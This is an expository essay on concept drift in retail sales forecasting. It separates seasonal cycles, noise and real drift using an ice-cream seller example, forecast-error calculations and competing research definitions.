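Heat can also reduce sales. Fortune (2024) quotes the finance chief of Unilever, which owned Magnum and Ben & Jerry's, as saying "There's a sweet spot for temperature", above which people buy cold drinks instead. The company said that a hot and rainy British summer had contributed to a 10% fall in the volume of ice cream it sold. We can't separate the effects of heat, rain and prices using one summer at one company. But if the sweet spot is real, a hot year may change the shape of the sales curve as well as moving it forward.

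Warm spells can come months before the high season. In February 2023, temperatures in the Canadian cities of Kitchener and Waterloo reached a record 14.2°C, and ice-cream sales rose at a chain of 28 shops in the area, according to Canadian Grocer's *Forecasting demand* (2023), which gives no figure for the increase. A seller who mistook this rise for the start of the season would have ordered summer stock for the rest of the winter. In the two-level example, the prior chance that the high season has begun should be far below 0.3 in February, so a week of high sales should change the forecast much less.

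Clothing sales depend on the weather in a similar way. *Estimation of non-catastrophic weather impacts for retail industry* finds that deviations from normal temperature strongly affect sales in a fashion shop, and that snowfall affects them after a delay. A calendar input can supply only the normal temperature for the date, so a model needs weather data to account for the deviations.

Garden centres have some of the most sudden seasonal swings in sales in retail. *Forecasting seasonally fluctuating sales of perishable products in the horticultural industry* (Eiglsperger, Haselbeck and colleagues, 2024) compared three classical forecasting methods with twelve machine learning methods. The study found that inputs describing the calendar, the weather and the statistics of past sales were critical for reliable forecasts, while frequent model updates made almost no difference.

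That last result may seem odd if an uncertain season is a form of drift, since the usual response to drift is to update the model. One explanation is that the weather inputs already accounted for the shift in timing. If warm days raise sales by the same amount every year, an early spring is just an early run of warm days, and the model doesn't need to learn a new relation to handle it. Or the relation may have happened to be stable over the years in the data. Eiglsperger and colleagues' summary doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

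### When the uncertainty ends

If temperature explains the timing, the seller can add it to the model as an input. The relation P(Y | week, temperature) may then be the same every year, even though P(Y | week) changes with when the warm weather comes. This accounts for the misses in past weeks, but to predict future weeks the seller has to forecast the temperature, so the uncertainty is now in the inputs rather than in the relation.

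How much uncertainty remains about the timing depends on how far ahead the seller is looking. A weather forecast on a Friday gives a good idea of whether the coming week will be warm, but no forecast in January can show whether the third week of April will be. So the timing of the same spring's warm weather can be nearly certain for a seller who orders ice cream a few days ahead and quite uncertain for the factory that has to make it months earlier.

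Dates can also be uncertain because people choose them. Amazon, for example, sets the date of Prime Day, its yearly sale for Prime subscribers. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) lists every Prime Day since the first in 2015, and nine of the first eleven fell between 8 and 17 July. The exceptions were in October 2020 and June 2021, which Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q1 sales rise 17%* links to the pandemic and the recovery from it. At the start of 2026, a forecaster with only this record would have predicted July.

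The sale ran from 23 to 26 June. Outsiders learned this in stages:

1. On 29 April, Amazon (2026) announced that Prime Day would take place in June in most countries, but gave no dates.
2. A later press release from Amazon gave the four days for the United States. It listed 21 other countries that would hold the sale in June.
3. Members in Australia, Brazil, India and Japan still knew only that theirs would come "later this summer".

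A rival shop forecasting its June sales in March had several possible sources to consider. Prime Day's past dates gave no sign that it would move. Citing Reuters, TechRepublic's *Amazon Moves Prime Day, Keeps Four-Day Shopping Event for 2026* (2026) reports that the company took major global events into account when it chose the date. Amazon's own planners presumably knew the date first. By the middle of June, the rival shop could have set a calendar input to 1 for the four days and forecast the event as it would Easter, but a shop in Japan could not yet do so.

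Moving Prime Day from the third quarter to the second distorted Amazon's growth figures. In its July results, Amazon (2026) forecast that third-quarter sales would grow 9% to 12% from a year earlier. It said growth would be nearly four percentage points higher if Prime Day were excluded from both years. A forecaster who assumed Prime Day always fell in the third quarter would have predicted too much for that quarter and too little for the second.

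Forecasters know the date of Easter in advance, but they don't know the date of Prime Day until Amazon announces it, or the start of the ice-cream season until warm weather arrives. Whether a moving event counts as drift therefore depends on both the event and what the forecaster knows when making the forecast.

### If chance draws the date from a fixed distribution, has anything changed?

A statistician could object that none of this is change. If φ comes from the same bell curve every year, sales in week 17 also have the same distribution every year. They centre on 300 with a standard deviation of about 72 units, which combines the uncertain timing with the weekly noise. The process draws a date and then generates weekly sales, and neither step changes. For a forecaster who describes both steps, the source is fixed and φ is only another kind of noise.

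Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, examine a pure form of this case. Their process is

X(t) = sin(t + U)

where chance draws U once, at the beginning, and it then stays the same for the whole record. If U is equally likely to be anywhere in the cycle, from 0 to 2π, the process is stationary in their sense, which means that X(t) has the same distribution at every time t. At any moment, across all the records that chance might have produced, some waves are at their peak, some are in their trough and the rest are in between, always in the same proportions. If the range of U falls even slightly short of the full cycle, this balance fails and the process is no longer stationary.

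That balance doesn't help someone forecast a single record. A forecaster who knows only the fixed distribution can do no better than predict 0 at every time, with a typical error of 1/√2, or about 0.71. But two observations are almost always enough to find U exactly. A sine wave takes any given value at most twice per cycle, so one observation leaves at most two candidates, and a second rules one out unless it comes a whole number of half-cycles later. The forecaster can then predict the rest of the record without error, and the predictions are the same whether U could have come from the whole cycle or only from most of it.

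Another of their examples is closer to the seller's yearly draw. A rule assigns each case to one of two classes, and after every N cases a completely new rule, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, replaces it. The process as a whole is stationary, but a model that learned the old rule is useless after each replacement. Hinder and colleagues conclude that drift is a "path-wise notion", a property of the one record that a forecaster sees rather than of the average over all the records that might have occurred. They propose a general definition based on this idea.

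Their experiments support this for detection as well. In a process that jumps once at a random time, a standard change-point method found the jump to within two observations, whether or not the process was stationary. Two common tests for stationarity also gave the same results on the stationary and non-stationary versions. When the researchers shifted periodic waves forward in time halfway through a record, none of the five existing methods they tried detected the change. Their own method detected it by fitting a periodic curve to the whole record and checking whether the smoothed residuals still contained a pattern. The waves were artificial, with added noise, but the result suggests that even methods designed to detect change can easily miss a shift in seasonal timing.

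The objection holds for long-term planning. A factory that plans several years ahead and has no information about any particular spring can treat φ as a fixed source of risk. It has nothing to detect and no reason to discard old records. It needs a good estimate of how much the date varies, which takes years to get because each year supplies only one value of φ. After ten years, an estimated standard deviation of three weeks would have a standard error of about 0.7 weeks.

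During the season, the two-step description only restates the seller's problem, because the useful forecast for May depends on this year's φ and not on the distribution that produced it. If the extra spread in week 17 were ordinary noise, which affects only one week's sales, a surprisingly good week 16 would not help predict week 17. But the date affects every week until the season ends, so the two weeks' deviations from the long-run average have a correlation of about 0.88, and one good week is strong evidence that the next will be good too.

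## Why is random deviation from a fixed source not drift?

A source is a distribution, so it can produce a different figure every week without changing. In late April the seller's source centres on 300 units with a standard deviation of 25. Sales of 270, 310 and 340 can all come from it, just as a fair die can show a two and then a six. This variation isn't drift because the source stays the same.

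The 40-unit miss in the coach-party week was not unusual. If the noise follows a bell curve, a seller who knows the seasonal curve exactly will still miss by 40 units or more, in either direction, in about 11% of weeks, or five or six times a year. In half of all years, the largest miss is more than 62 units, slightly more than the 60 units a week that the seller lost to the supermarket in October. The size of a single miss therefore can't show whether the source has changed.

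Drift changes the best forecast for later weeks, while noise does not. The coach party's visit leaves the next week's forecast unchanged, but once the supermarket has filled its freezer, the best forecast is a fifth lower from then on.

*How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, an article for forecasting practitioners, similarly distinguishes avoidable from unavoidable error. Bias, or forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, is avoidable in principle. It can arise after a major structural change, but a good algorithm should detect and correct it before it builds up. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because demand always contains some randomness. For the seller, this unavoidable error is 25 units, and a better model of the same inputs cannot reduce it.

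### Chance surges among slow-selling goods

Chance produces more surprises when a shop watches many products at once. If customers buy a product independently of one another and at a steady average rate, its daily sales follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ units a day, the probability of selling exactly k units is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 4 units, it will sell 9 or more, over twice its average, on about 2.1% of days. In a shop with 1,000 such products, about 21 will sell that many on an average day and about 18 will sell nothing, even though none of the sources has changed. A bell curve with the same average and spread would predict only about 12 products selling 9 or more, because the Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail.

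A manager who investigates every surge will seldom find a real change. Suppose one of the 1,000 products doubled its average to 8 units a day that morning. It has a 41% chance of selling 9 or more, so the list of surges contains on average 0.4 products with a real change and 21.3 that surged by chance. About one surge in 50 reflects a real change. If the manager waits a day and keeps only the products that surge again, the list contains on average 0.17 products with a real change and 0.46 that surged by chance both days, so about one in four reflects a real change.

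The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its average. Daily sales that average 4 units have a standard deviation of 2, or half the average, while sales that average 400 have a standard deviation of 20, or 5%. Adding products together also makes the standard deviation smaller relative to the average. The shop's 1,000 products sell 4,000 units a day in total, with a standard deviation of about 63 units, or less than 2%.

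*Are advanced sales forecasting methods really better simple ones*, an article from the Belgian research centre Sirris, describes a forecasting competition in which the best method improved forecasts of a store's total sales by 31%, but forecasts of single items in a store by only 3%. Noise may help explain the difference, because it probably makes up more of the error for a single item and no method can remove it.

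Slow and irregular sales are common. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) classifies about 75,000 sales series from one retail dataset. About 70% are intermittent, which means many periods pass without a sale. Another 23% are lumpy, with gaps between sales and widely varying quantities, and only 2% are smooth. In lumpy series, chance surges can be more frequent than the Poisson formula implies, because one customer may buy six units at once.

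### What it costs to react to noise

If the seller subtracts the seasonal swing from each week's sales, the remaining figures vary around a constant 300 units, with a noise variance of σ². A seller who believes that demand has moved to each new figure will use that figure as the next week's forecast. The forecast error is then the difference between two independent noise terms, so the mean squared error is σ² + σ² = 2σ². With σ = 25, the RMSE is about 35 units.

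Averaging the last n figures divides the variance of the noise in the forecast by n. The mean squared error falls to σ²(1 + 1/n), where the 1 stands for noise in the week ahead.

Exponential smoothing is a common compromise. It moves the forecast a fraction α of the way towards the latest figure:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest sales − old forecast)

Week after week, this gives the latest figure a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. To find the variance of the noise in the forecast, we multiply σ² by the sum of the squared weights, which is α/(2 − α). Adding σ² for the week ahead gives

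mean squared error = σ² + σ²α/(2 − α) = 2σ²/(2 − α)

| Forecast | Mean squared error | RMSE in units |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure (α = 1) | 2σ² | 35.4 |
| Average of 4 weeks, or smoothing with α = 0.4 | 1.25σ² | 28.0 |
| Smoothing with α = 0.2 | 1.11σ² | 26.4 |
| Average of 10 weeks | 1.10σ² | 26.2 |
| Smoothing with α = 0.1 | 1.05σ² | 25.6 |
| Average of 52 weeks | 1.02σ² | 25.2 |
| True level, known exactly | σ² | 25.0 |

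Underlying demand is constant in every row, so all the error above 25 units comes from the forecast following noise in past sales. Following this noise also makes orders less steady. A seller who orders whatever sold last week typically changes the order by 35 units from one week to the next, compared with about 9 units for a seller who uses the four-week average.

Reacting quickly helps when the level really changes. After the supermarket takes 60 units a week from the seller, last week's figure gives the right level from the second week onwards. The four-week average is still 45, 30 and then 15 units too high, which adds 3,150 to its total squared error. But each week, noise adds 0.75 × 625, or about 469, more to the squared error of last week's figure than to that of the average. After seven weeks this cancels the advantage, so last week's figure is the better choice only if losses of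 this size come more often than once every seven weeks.

Forecasters often choose the length of a moving average by habit. Svetunkov and Petropoulos (2017) derived two statistical models that underlie the simple moving average and used them to select its length automatically.

More elaborate methods don't necessarily avoid the problem. Sirris reports that 92.5% of the teams in the competition failed to beat simple exponential smoothing and only 48% beat the naive method. This may be because a flexible model can fit the noise in past sales as if it were a pattern.

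### Outliers, blips and changes in variance

If a film crew buys 200 ice creams in week 17 and sales reach 500, the total is eight standard deviations above the forecast. Sales that follow a bell curve would almost never be this high. Forecasters can still treat the week as noise by assuming that the source includes rare large orders, which give its distribution a longer tail.

Under the formal definition of drift, the concept is unstable if the sources at any two times differ, so someone could describe the week as a single draw from a separate "film-crew source". One observation isn't enough to tell which description is right. Either way, the following week's forecast returns to the usual curve because the film crew has left.

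A blip lasts longer than one observation but ends soon. Roadworks might keep half the kiosk's customers away for three weeks, so that sales without the seasonal swing are about 150 units instead of 300. Sales in those weeks come from a different source. If the seller had no warning, the change meets the definition of drift, but the old source returns before a new model can become useful. A one-day event such as Cyber Monday can also be called a blip.

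Adapting to a blip can make the seller's forecasts wrong both during the blip and after it. A four-week average is too high during the roadworks and too low once the customers return. For the first four weeks after the road reopens, it forecasts about 188, 188, 225 and 263 units, when sales are already back to 300.

A lasting change in the variance is drift even if the average stays the same, because the source is the whole distribution. Coach companies might start using a car park near the kiosk, bringing crowds in some weeks and driving away local customers in others. Average sales might stay at 300 while the standard deviation rises from 25 to 50.

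The best single forecast would still be 300, so re-estimating the average would not improve it. But the range that contains sales in about 19 weeks out of 20 would widen from 250–350 to 200–400. Sales would fall outside the old range in about 32% of weeks. A reserve of 50 extra units would run out about once every six weeks, instead of about once every 44.

The rule for known seasons also applies to the variance. If sales are more erratic in July than in January by the same amount every year, the seller can include this difference in the seasonal pattern, and there is no drift.

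### Why early drift looks like noise

Although the definition separates noise from drift clearly, the two are often hard to tell apart in the data, especially early in a gradual drift, as Žliobaitė notes. While the supermarket discounts its ice cream in only one week out of five, the kiosk might sell 240 units instead of 300 in those weeks. Chance alone would produce a figure that low about once in 120 weeks, so the seller could easily dismiss the first one as bad luck.

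The fall in average sales would take a long time to detect. Losing 60 units in one week out of five lowers the average by only 12, and the mixture of good and bad weeks raises the standard deviation from 25 to about 35. The seller would need about 33 weeks of sales before a 12-unit fall was twice its standard error. By then the supermarket might be discounting in most weeks.

The same problem can arise within seconds in industrial sensor data. Žliobaitė's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Training Set Formation* (2010), studies an experimental boiler whose fuel container stands on scales. The weight falls as the fuel burns and rises sharply when an operator adds more. Jammed fuel can also briefly push the reading up. At first such a spike looks just like the start of refuelling, and Žliobaitė concludes that an observer can confirm an outlier only after some time. The spikes are always upward, so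 a plain average overstates the weight.

Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call the general problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity". While one normal pattern replaces another, stretches of data resemble both. An anomaly that keeps returning can also look like the start of a new normal pattern. Confusing drift with anomalies makes detection less accurate and causes unnecessary model updates.

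Park and colleagues give the example of rainfall in Wabush, a town in eastern Canada. One pattern of heavy rain is rare over the whole record but common every summer, so methods that look for globally rare patterns wrongly flag it as abnormal. Their method, AnDri, stores normal patterns and activates only those that have been frequent recently. On six real datasets it matched or beat existing methods, with the largest gains where short-lived patterns recurred in a single series. A new pattern is still ambiguous, because AnDri needs several occurrences before it can treat the pattern as normal.

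### When noise has a cause the seller didn't record

The coach party caused the extra sales in April, but those sales counted as noise because the seller's model had no input for coaches. If coach drivers always phoned ahead, the seller could add their bookings to the model. The noise would then be smaller, even though the customers had not changed.

Promotions can create much more of this apparent noise. The earlier product sells 100 units in an ordinary week and 250 in a promotion week, and promotions occur at random in one week out of ten. If a forecaster has no record of promotions, they alone give sales a standard deviation of 45 units. Adding "promotion or not" as an input removes all of this unexplained variation.

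*SKU demand forecasting in the presence of promotions* (2009), a study of grocery sales, found that simple methods performed very well in periods without promotions, but regression trees (decision trees that forecast a number) with explicit inputs were substantially more accurate in periods with promotions. This fits the calculation above, because part of the apparent randomness becomes predictable once a forecaster knows about the promotions.

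Žliobaitė's thesis uses the term hidden context for information that affects the outcome but isn't among the model's inputs. Her example is temperature in a model of ice-cream sales. A hidden cause such as a promotion acts as noise if it occurs independently from week to week and its frequency stays the same. If promotions unexpectedly become more common, average sales rise, and this is drift for a forecaster with no record of promotions.

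### Unpredictable products at a food wholesaler

Forecasters can avoid fitting noise by using complex models only for products whose sales contain a pattern. Žliobaitė, Bakker and Pechenizkiy (2012), in *Beating the baseline prediction in food sales*, sorted a food wholesaler's products into "predictable" and "random" and used a moving average for the random ones. They describe beating a simple moving average across a number of products as "a non-trivial task".

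Žliobaitė's thesis gives figures for an earlier version of this approach. The data cover weekly sales of 538 products at the wholesaler Sligro over 119 weeks, from July 2006 to October 2008. Sligro forecast sales with a six-week moving average, which its staff corrected by hand. Žliobaitė described each product's sales history with twelve features, including the gap between its mean and median, the strength of its yearly cycle, and how often sales crossed certain levels. A classifier trained on 438 products used these features to label the other 100 "predictable" or "unpredictable".

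Each score below is an average error divided by the error from repeating last week's figure, so a method scoring below 1 beats that simple forecast. Žliobaitė calls the more complex method the "intelligent" predictor.

| Test products | Last week's figure | Six-week average | "Intelligent" predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 "predictable" | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| 80 "unpredictable" | 1.000 | 1.383 | 1.762 |

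Pure noise would not produce the bottom row. If sales varied independently around a fixed level, the formulas above would give the six-week average a score of √((1 + 1/6)/2), or about 0.76. Its actual score was 1.38, so last week's figure contained information about the current level that the longer average had diluted. In an earlier round of the experiment, no method beat last week's figure for 200 of the 438 training products, and the six-week average was best for only 36.

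Some of the "unpredictable" products had probably changed level. Žliobaitė found series that jumped or dropped sharply at New Year, and she guessed that the company had renegotiated contracts with its suppliers. Her program discarded the earlier history if the averages for two years differed by more than their mean. Even so, most of the products with the worst forecasts had a hump in sales around New Year. A label such as "random" can therefore cover unrecorded causes and real drift as well as noise.

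A few products may have distorted the averages. The intelligent predictor's worst score on a single product was 8.5. *Food wholesales prediction* (2009), a companion paper, warns that averaging the errors across products that behave differently can be misleading.

The 5% gain on the predictable products is also optimistic, because the classifier used each test product's full sales history, including the weeks being forecast. In a more realistic test, Žliobaitė started it with only a year of earlier sales. The overall score was 1.014 when each product kept its first label and 0.995 when the classifier reassigned the labels every week. Updating the labels helped, but even then the system was barely better than repeating last week's figure.

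Product type was a poor guide to predictability. One brand of toilet paper was among the six products with the best forecasts, and another was among the six with the worst. Meat and coffee also appeared in both groups.

Ma and Fildes (2020), in *Retail sales forecasting with meta learning*, replaced the division into two classes with neural networks that learn features directly from past sales and use them to weight a combination of several forecasting methods. The networks can then give the simplest methods more weight for a product whose sales are mostly noise, without anyone having to label the product random.

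## Do researchers agree on what counts as drift?

Researchers largely agree that random noise is not drift, but they disagree about whether seasonal changes are. Some count every change in the data's distribution as drift, including the rise in ice-cream sales each summer. Others count only changes that nobody could have foreseen, or only changes that a model cannot handle.

Inconsistent terminology makes this disagreement hard to see. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) found that researchers use several names for the same kind of drift and the same name for different kinds. They list seasonality among the causes of concept drift. Žliobaitė had already described the terminology as unsettled in 2010. Data miners used "concept drift" for what statisticians called non-stationarity and researchers in evolutionary computation called a changing environment.

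### Any difference between two times

The broadest definition has a single condition. For Webb and colleagues, concept drift occurs between times t and u whenever

P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y)

The seller's sales have different distributions in January and July, so there is drift every year, however well the seller knows the season. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses an equivalent condition, under which drift exists if and only if the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. An ordinary season meets this condition, because the week of the year accounts for about 97% of the variance in the seller's sales.

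Webb and colleagues sort seasons into types instead of excluding them. When concepts return in a fixed order, they call the pattern cyclical drift, and their example is a city's weather over the four seasons. If b_a is the time at which the a-th stable concept begins, and a cycle contains i concepts, then

D(b_a, b_{a+i}) = 0 for every a

D is the distance between the distributions at two times, so a distance of zero means that the same distribution has returned. A year with one low season and one high season has i = 2. The seller's smooth curve fits this scheme less well because it never stays at one level, so each week would have to be its own concept, with 52 in a cycle.

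A cycle can be regular in some ways and irregular in others. Webb and colleagues distinguish its frequency, the length of each concept, the length of each transition, and the times at which concepts and transitions begin. Any of these can be fixed or can vary. Suppose the high season starts in week 17 one year, week 14 the next and week 18 the year after, always at once and always for 26 weeks:

- **The frequency is fixed.** The formula requires only that each season, moved forward by 52 weeks, overlaps with the same season a year later.
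- **The onset varies.** The first two starts are 49 weeks apart, and the next two are 56 weeks apart.
- **The duration varies.** The high season always lasts 26 weeks, but the low seasons in between last 23 and 30 weeks.

An ice-cream season with an uncertain start is therefore cyclical drift with a fixed frequency and a varying onset.

Žliobaitė uses predictability to decide whether a change is drift, while Webb and colleagues use it to describe changes they already call drift. Webb and colleagues regard the fixed kinds of cycle as inherently predictable, because a forecaster can infer the constant, and a stock market crash as relatively hard to predict. They add that predictability should influence the choice of algorithm, so the two approaches can lead to the same advice about an ordinary summer.

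### Cyber Monday: a blip or an outlier?

Cyber Monday is the Monday after Thanksgiving, when online shops in the United States offer large one-day discounts. Webb and colleagues class it as blip drift. They distinguish blip drift from an outlier, which is a single abnormal observation and belongs to the separate subject of anomaly detection.

By this distinction, whether Cyber Monday is a blip or an outlier can depend on how often a shop records its sales. Hourly figures include 24 unusual observations that day, which make a blip, while daily totals include only one, which looks like an outlier. The formula for blip drift doesn't settle the matter because, like the formula for sudden drift, it limits the time between the end of one stable concept and the start of the next, but not how long the blip itself lasts.

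Webb and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether blips, such as the effect of Cyber Monday on a shop's sales, count as drift. Under Žliobaitė's definition, the answer would depend on what the shop knows. Anyone can work out the date of Cyber Monday years ahead, and a shop with sales records from several previous Cyber Mondays can estimate the effect, as it would for Easter. A shop taking part for the first time knows the date but can only guess at the effect.

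### How recent papers use the term

The broad definition is common in recent machine-learning papers, which often give seasons as examples of recurring drift:

- *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the difference in public transport use between the working week and the weekend.
- *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) also describes a weekend pattern as recurring drift.
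- *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data, gives the four seasons of the year.
- Khan and Sadaoui give the rise in spending during the holidays, and the higher heart rates of people who are less active in winter.

Under Žliobaitė's rule, none of these examples would count as drift for a forecaster who knew the pattern and its dates. But they come from passages that introduce standard terms, and several of the papers rely on the same earlier surveys. The examples are therefore better evidence of common usage than of independent conclusions about seasons.

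Researchers sometimes treat seasons more narrowly in experiments than their terminology suggests. In their work on supply chains, Alam and colleagues write that seasonal patterns "represent recurring drift", but their forecasting model's inputs include the month, the day of the week, holidays and sales 364 days earlier. The model therefore already has the information it needs to forecast an ordinary holiday season. To test their detectors, they cut holiday demand by 40%, which changes the season itself. If unforeseen, such a change would also be drift under the narrow definition.

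Barboza and colleagues likewise treat seasons in two ways. They give the change of seasons as an example of recurrence, which they simulate by bringing back an earlier version of the model that generates the data. But their data generator also has a separate seasonal term:

A sin(2πt/T + φ)

Here A is the height of the seasonal wave, T its period and φ its timing. The term acts alongside the drift events, but the researchers switched it off when they tested how each type of drift affects the data, so that any change they observed would come from the drift alone. For this purpose, they treated the seasonal wave as separate from drift.

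Their causal definition could justify this treatment because it defines drift as a change in the model that generates the data. A wave with constant amplitude A, period T and phase φ changes the distribution of sales from week to week, but the equation that produces those sales stays the same. An unannounced change in φ would alter the equation.

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) reserves "concept drift" for changes in the relation between outside inputs and the series to be forecast. It calls changes in the mean, variance or autocorrelation of a single series "temporal shift". The distinction doesn't depend on whether anyone expected the change. Under this definition, a seller who recorded only past sales could never face concept drift, even after losing a fifth of the customers to the supermarket. A seller who also recorded the temperature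 would face it if hot days stopped raising sales.

### Tensions in the narrow definition

Researchers who require drift to be unforeseeable don't always keep to that requirement. In her 2010 overview, Žliobaitė relies on a condition about certainty to exclude known seasons from her formula for drift. Later she treats predictability as part of the learning method's design, "not the change itself", which seems to remove the basis for excluding regular seasons.

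Her statement that periodic seasonality is not a "concept drift problem" suggests a way to reconcile the two passages. On this reading, the source does change in summer, but the change does not create the problem that interests her, which is learning without knowing the next source for certain. The broad definition then describes a kind of change, and the narrow one describes a forecaster's problem. However, she also observes that traffic patterns change seasonally as well as permanently and concludes that traffic systems must be able to handle concept drift, which blurs this distinction.

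The later overview of applications by Žliobaitė and colleagues has a similar tension. Its introduction describes drift as "unexpected changes", but its list of properties for drift tasks includes predictable and identifiable changes. Its ice-cream example can count as unexpected because the start of the season is uncertain, but that doesn't explain why the list includes predictable changes in general.

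Read and Žliobaitė treat hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept, yet they include "seasonal" in a list of drift types. They also describe non-stationarity in a time series as equivalent to concept drift. Elsewhere they conclude that a steadily rising average, which makes a series non-stationary, cannot be drift if the rise continues predictably, though they add that it probably won't stay predictable in the long term. This conclusion contradicts the equivalence unless predictable change is an exception.

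In some learning tasks, the learner receives a label whenever one task ends and another begins. Read and Žliobaitė consider calling this "supervised concept drift adaptation" but find the phrase a contradiction in terms, because their narrow definition requires drift to be unpredictable.

The two narrow definitions also treat partly foreseeable changes differently. Suppose the supermarket announces in June that it will start selling ice cream "this autumn", so the seller can foresee the change but doesn't know the week. This is drift under the 2010 condition because the seller doesn't know the next source with certainty. The 2022 wording requires an "unforeseeable" change, so the answer depends on whether that word refers to the event or its exact date.

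### Change that a model cannot cope with

Hinder and colleagues consider what counts as drift in dependent data, where one observation carries information about the next. They reject stationarity as a test for drift. They also prove that essentially only constant records would pass a simple alternative test, which requires a single record to have the same value at any two times, so that test is far too strict to be useful.

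They suggest that, where people expect patterns such as seasonality, drift should mean an unexpected change, one that "our model cannot cope with without retraining". Their formal version of this idea is called consistency. It can be checked in principle as follows:

1. Choose a family of models, such as all flat lines or all waves that repeat every 52 weeks.
2. Find the member of the family that fits the whole record best.
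3. Divide the record into parts, fit a separate member of the same family to each part, and add up the errors.
4. If no division gives a smaller total error than the single model, the record is consistent with that family.

The seller's sales show how much the result depends on the family. The figures below exclude noise and give the typical error in units. Each wave can have any level, height and timing, but these stay fixed across the part of the record the seller fits it to.

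| Record | Family of models | One model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary year | Flat lines | 141 | 62, with one for each half of the year |
| One ordinary year | 52-week waves | 0 | 0 |
| A year with the season three weeks early, then one three weeks late | 52-week waves | 50 | 0, with one for each year |
| A year before the supermarket's arrival, then one after it | 52-week waves | 33 | 0, with one for each year |

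An ordinary year is consistent with waves but not with flat lines, because a high line for summer and a low one for winter fit much better than a single line. In the third row, no single wave can fit both years, so the record is inconsistent with waves. If the family of models allowed each year its own timing, one model would fit both years and the record would be consistent again.

This makes "without retraining" less clear than it first appears. A seller who updates φ every spring could call this retraining the model or using a model built to follow the season. Noise also complicates the check, because separate models can always fit the chance deviations in their own parts of the data a little better. Hinder and colleagues' practical test allows for this.

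### Four cases compared

The supermarket's unannounced arrival counts as drift under all three approaches, at least for a seller whose model can't account for it. The approaches differ more on the cases below. An asterisk marks an answer inferred from the definition rather than stated by the researchers.

| Case | Unforeseeable change (Žliobaitė; Read and Žliobaitė) | Any difference between two times (Webb and colleagues) | Change that requires retraining (Hinder and colleagues) |
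|---|---|---|---|
| Known yearly cycle | Not drift | Cyclical drift | Not drift if the model includes the cycle* |
| Yearly cycle with an uncertain start | Drift | Cyclical drift with a varying onset | Drift if the model's timing is fixed, but not if the model can adjust it* |
| One odd week caused by chance | Not drift | Not drift, but an outlier | Not drift* |
| Cyber Monday | Not drift if the date and effect are known* | Blip drift | Not drift if the model allows for the sale* |

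The researchers in the table agree only on whether the odd week counts as drift. They disagree about the known cycle, even though they could all use the same seasonal curve to forecast it.

### Is an alarm in June correct?

Suppose a drift detector compares the seller's sales in June (weeks 23 to 26) with those in March (weeks 10 to 13). Expected sales average 456 units in the June weeks and 178 in the March weeks. The difference of 278 is almost 16 times its standard error, so the detector will almost certainly raise an alarm.

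Under Webb and colleagues' definition, the alarm is correct because the distributions differ. Under Žliobaitė's, it is false because the seller knew summer was coming. Under Hinder and colleagues' criterion, it is correct if the seller's model is a flat line fitted in March, and false if the model is a seasonal curve that still forecasts well.

If the seller wants to know whether to discard old records, the alarm is misleading, because records from earlier Junes are still useful. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes the same problem for a model that classifies animal photographs. Pictures taken at night differ from a reference set that includes daytime pictures, so a plain test for equal distributions would raise an alarm at every step, and these expected differences would hide any unexpected ones.

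*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) lets the user specify which conditions may vary, and detects only changes that those conditions can't explain. If time of day may vary, a batch of night pictures can contain only wolves and owls without raising an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch is suspicious. The seller could specify the week of the year, so that sales of 450 would be normal in June and suspicious in January. A seller who wants an alarm every summer can leave the week out.

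### How the definition changes a detector's score

Lu and colleagues warn that a late or false alarm can prevent a learning system from following a new concept. To count false alarms, a researcher needs a list of the real drifts, and that list depends on the definition of drift.

Suppose sales switch between a low and a high level on the same two known dates each year for five years, and the supermarket's unannounced arrival changes them once more, making 11 changes in all. A detector run on raw sales raises an alarm at all 11, while one run on the residuals from a seasonal forecast raises an alarm only when the supermarket arrives.

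| Detector | Score if any difference is drift | Score if only unforeseeable change is drift |
|---|---|---|
| Watches raw sales | 11 drifts found, no false alarms | 1 drift found, 10 false alarms |
| Watches residuals | 1 drift found, 10 missed | 1 drift found, no false alarms |

Each detector gets a perfect score under one definition and a very poor one under the other. Researchers can also mix the two standards. Bayram and colleagues warn that detectors that compare distributions may raise false alarms, because a change in the distribution doesn't always make a model's predictions worse. An alarm about such a change would be correct under the broad formula.

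Real sales data are not labeled with when drift occurred, so Alam and colleagues added changes to their data at known times. In doing so, they decided in advance what the detectors should find. Read and Žliobaitė conclude that nobody has thoroughly examined how accurate drift detectors are in practice, because doing so takes human expertise and what counts as drift is subjective. Published false alarm rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers treated seasons the same way.

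The seller can use forecast errors to compare the detectors without settling on a definition of drift. If the seller acts on each detector's alarms for a year, the more useful detector is the one that leads to smaller errors. Read and Žliobaitė point out that accurate prediction doesn't require identifying the points of change.

### Does drift belong to the world or to the forecaster?

Under the broad definition, drift depends only on the process that generates the data. If two people disagree about whether the distribution of the same variables changed between March and June, at least one of them is wrong. Under the narrow definition, both can be right if they know different things. For example, before Amazon announced the date of Prime Day, its planners knew the date and a rival shop didn't. Hinder and colleagues' criterion also makes drift relative to the model.

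Under a relative definition, the seller can remove drift by adding the week of the year to the model, even though customers behave no differently. This is reasonable for forecasting, since the seller no longer has a problem to solve. It is less helpful to an economist who wants to know whether demand for ice cream has changed.

The broad definition also requires researchers to choose which variables to include and which periods to compare. A seller will usually find a different average in each successive 13-week period but an average of about 300 in every successive 52-week period. Barboza and colleagues cite work by Gower-Winter and colleagues (2026) showing that apparent drift can result from how researchers divide data into windows. Webb and colleagues also leave several thresholds open, including how long a concept must last to count as stable, because suitable values differ between fields.

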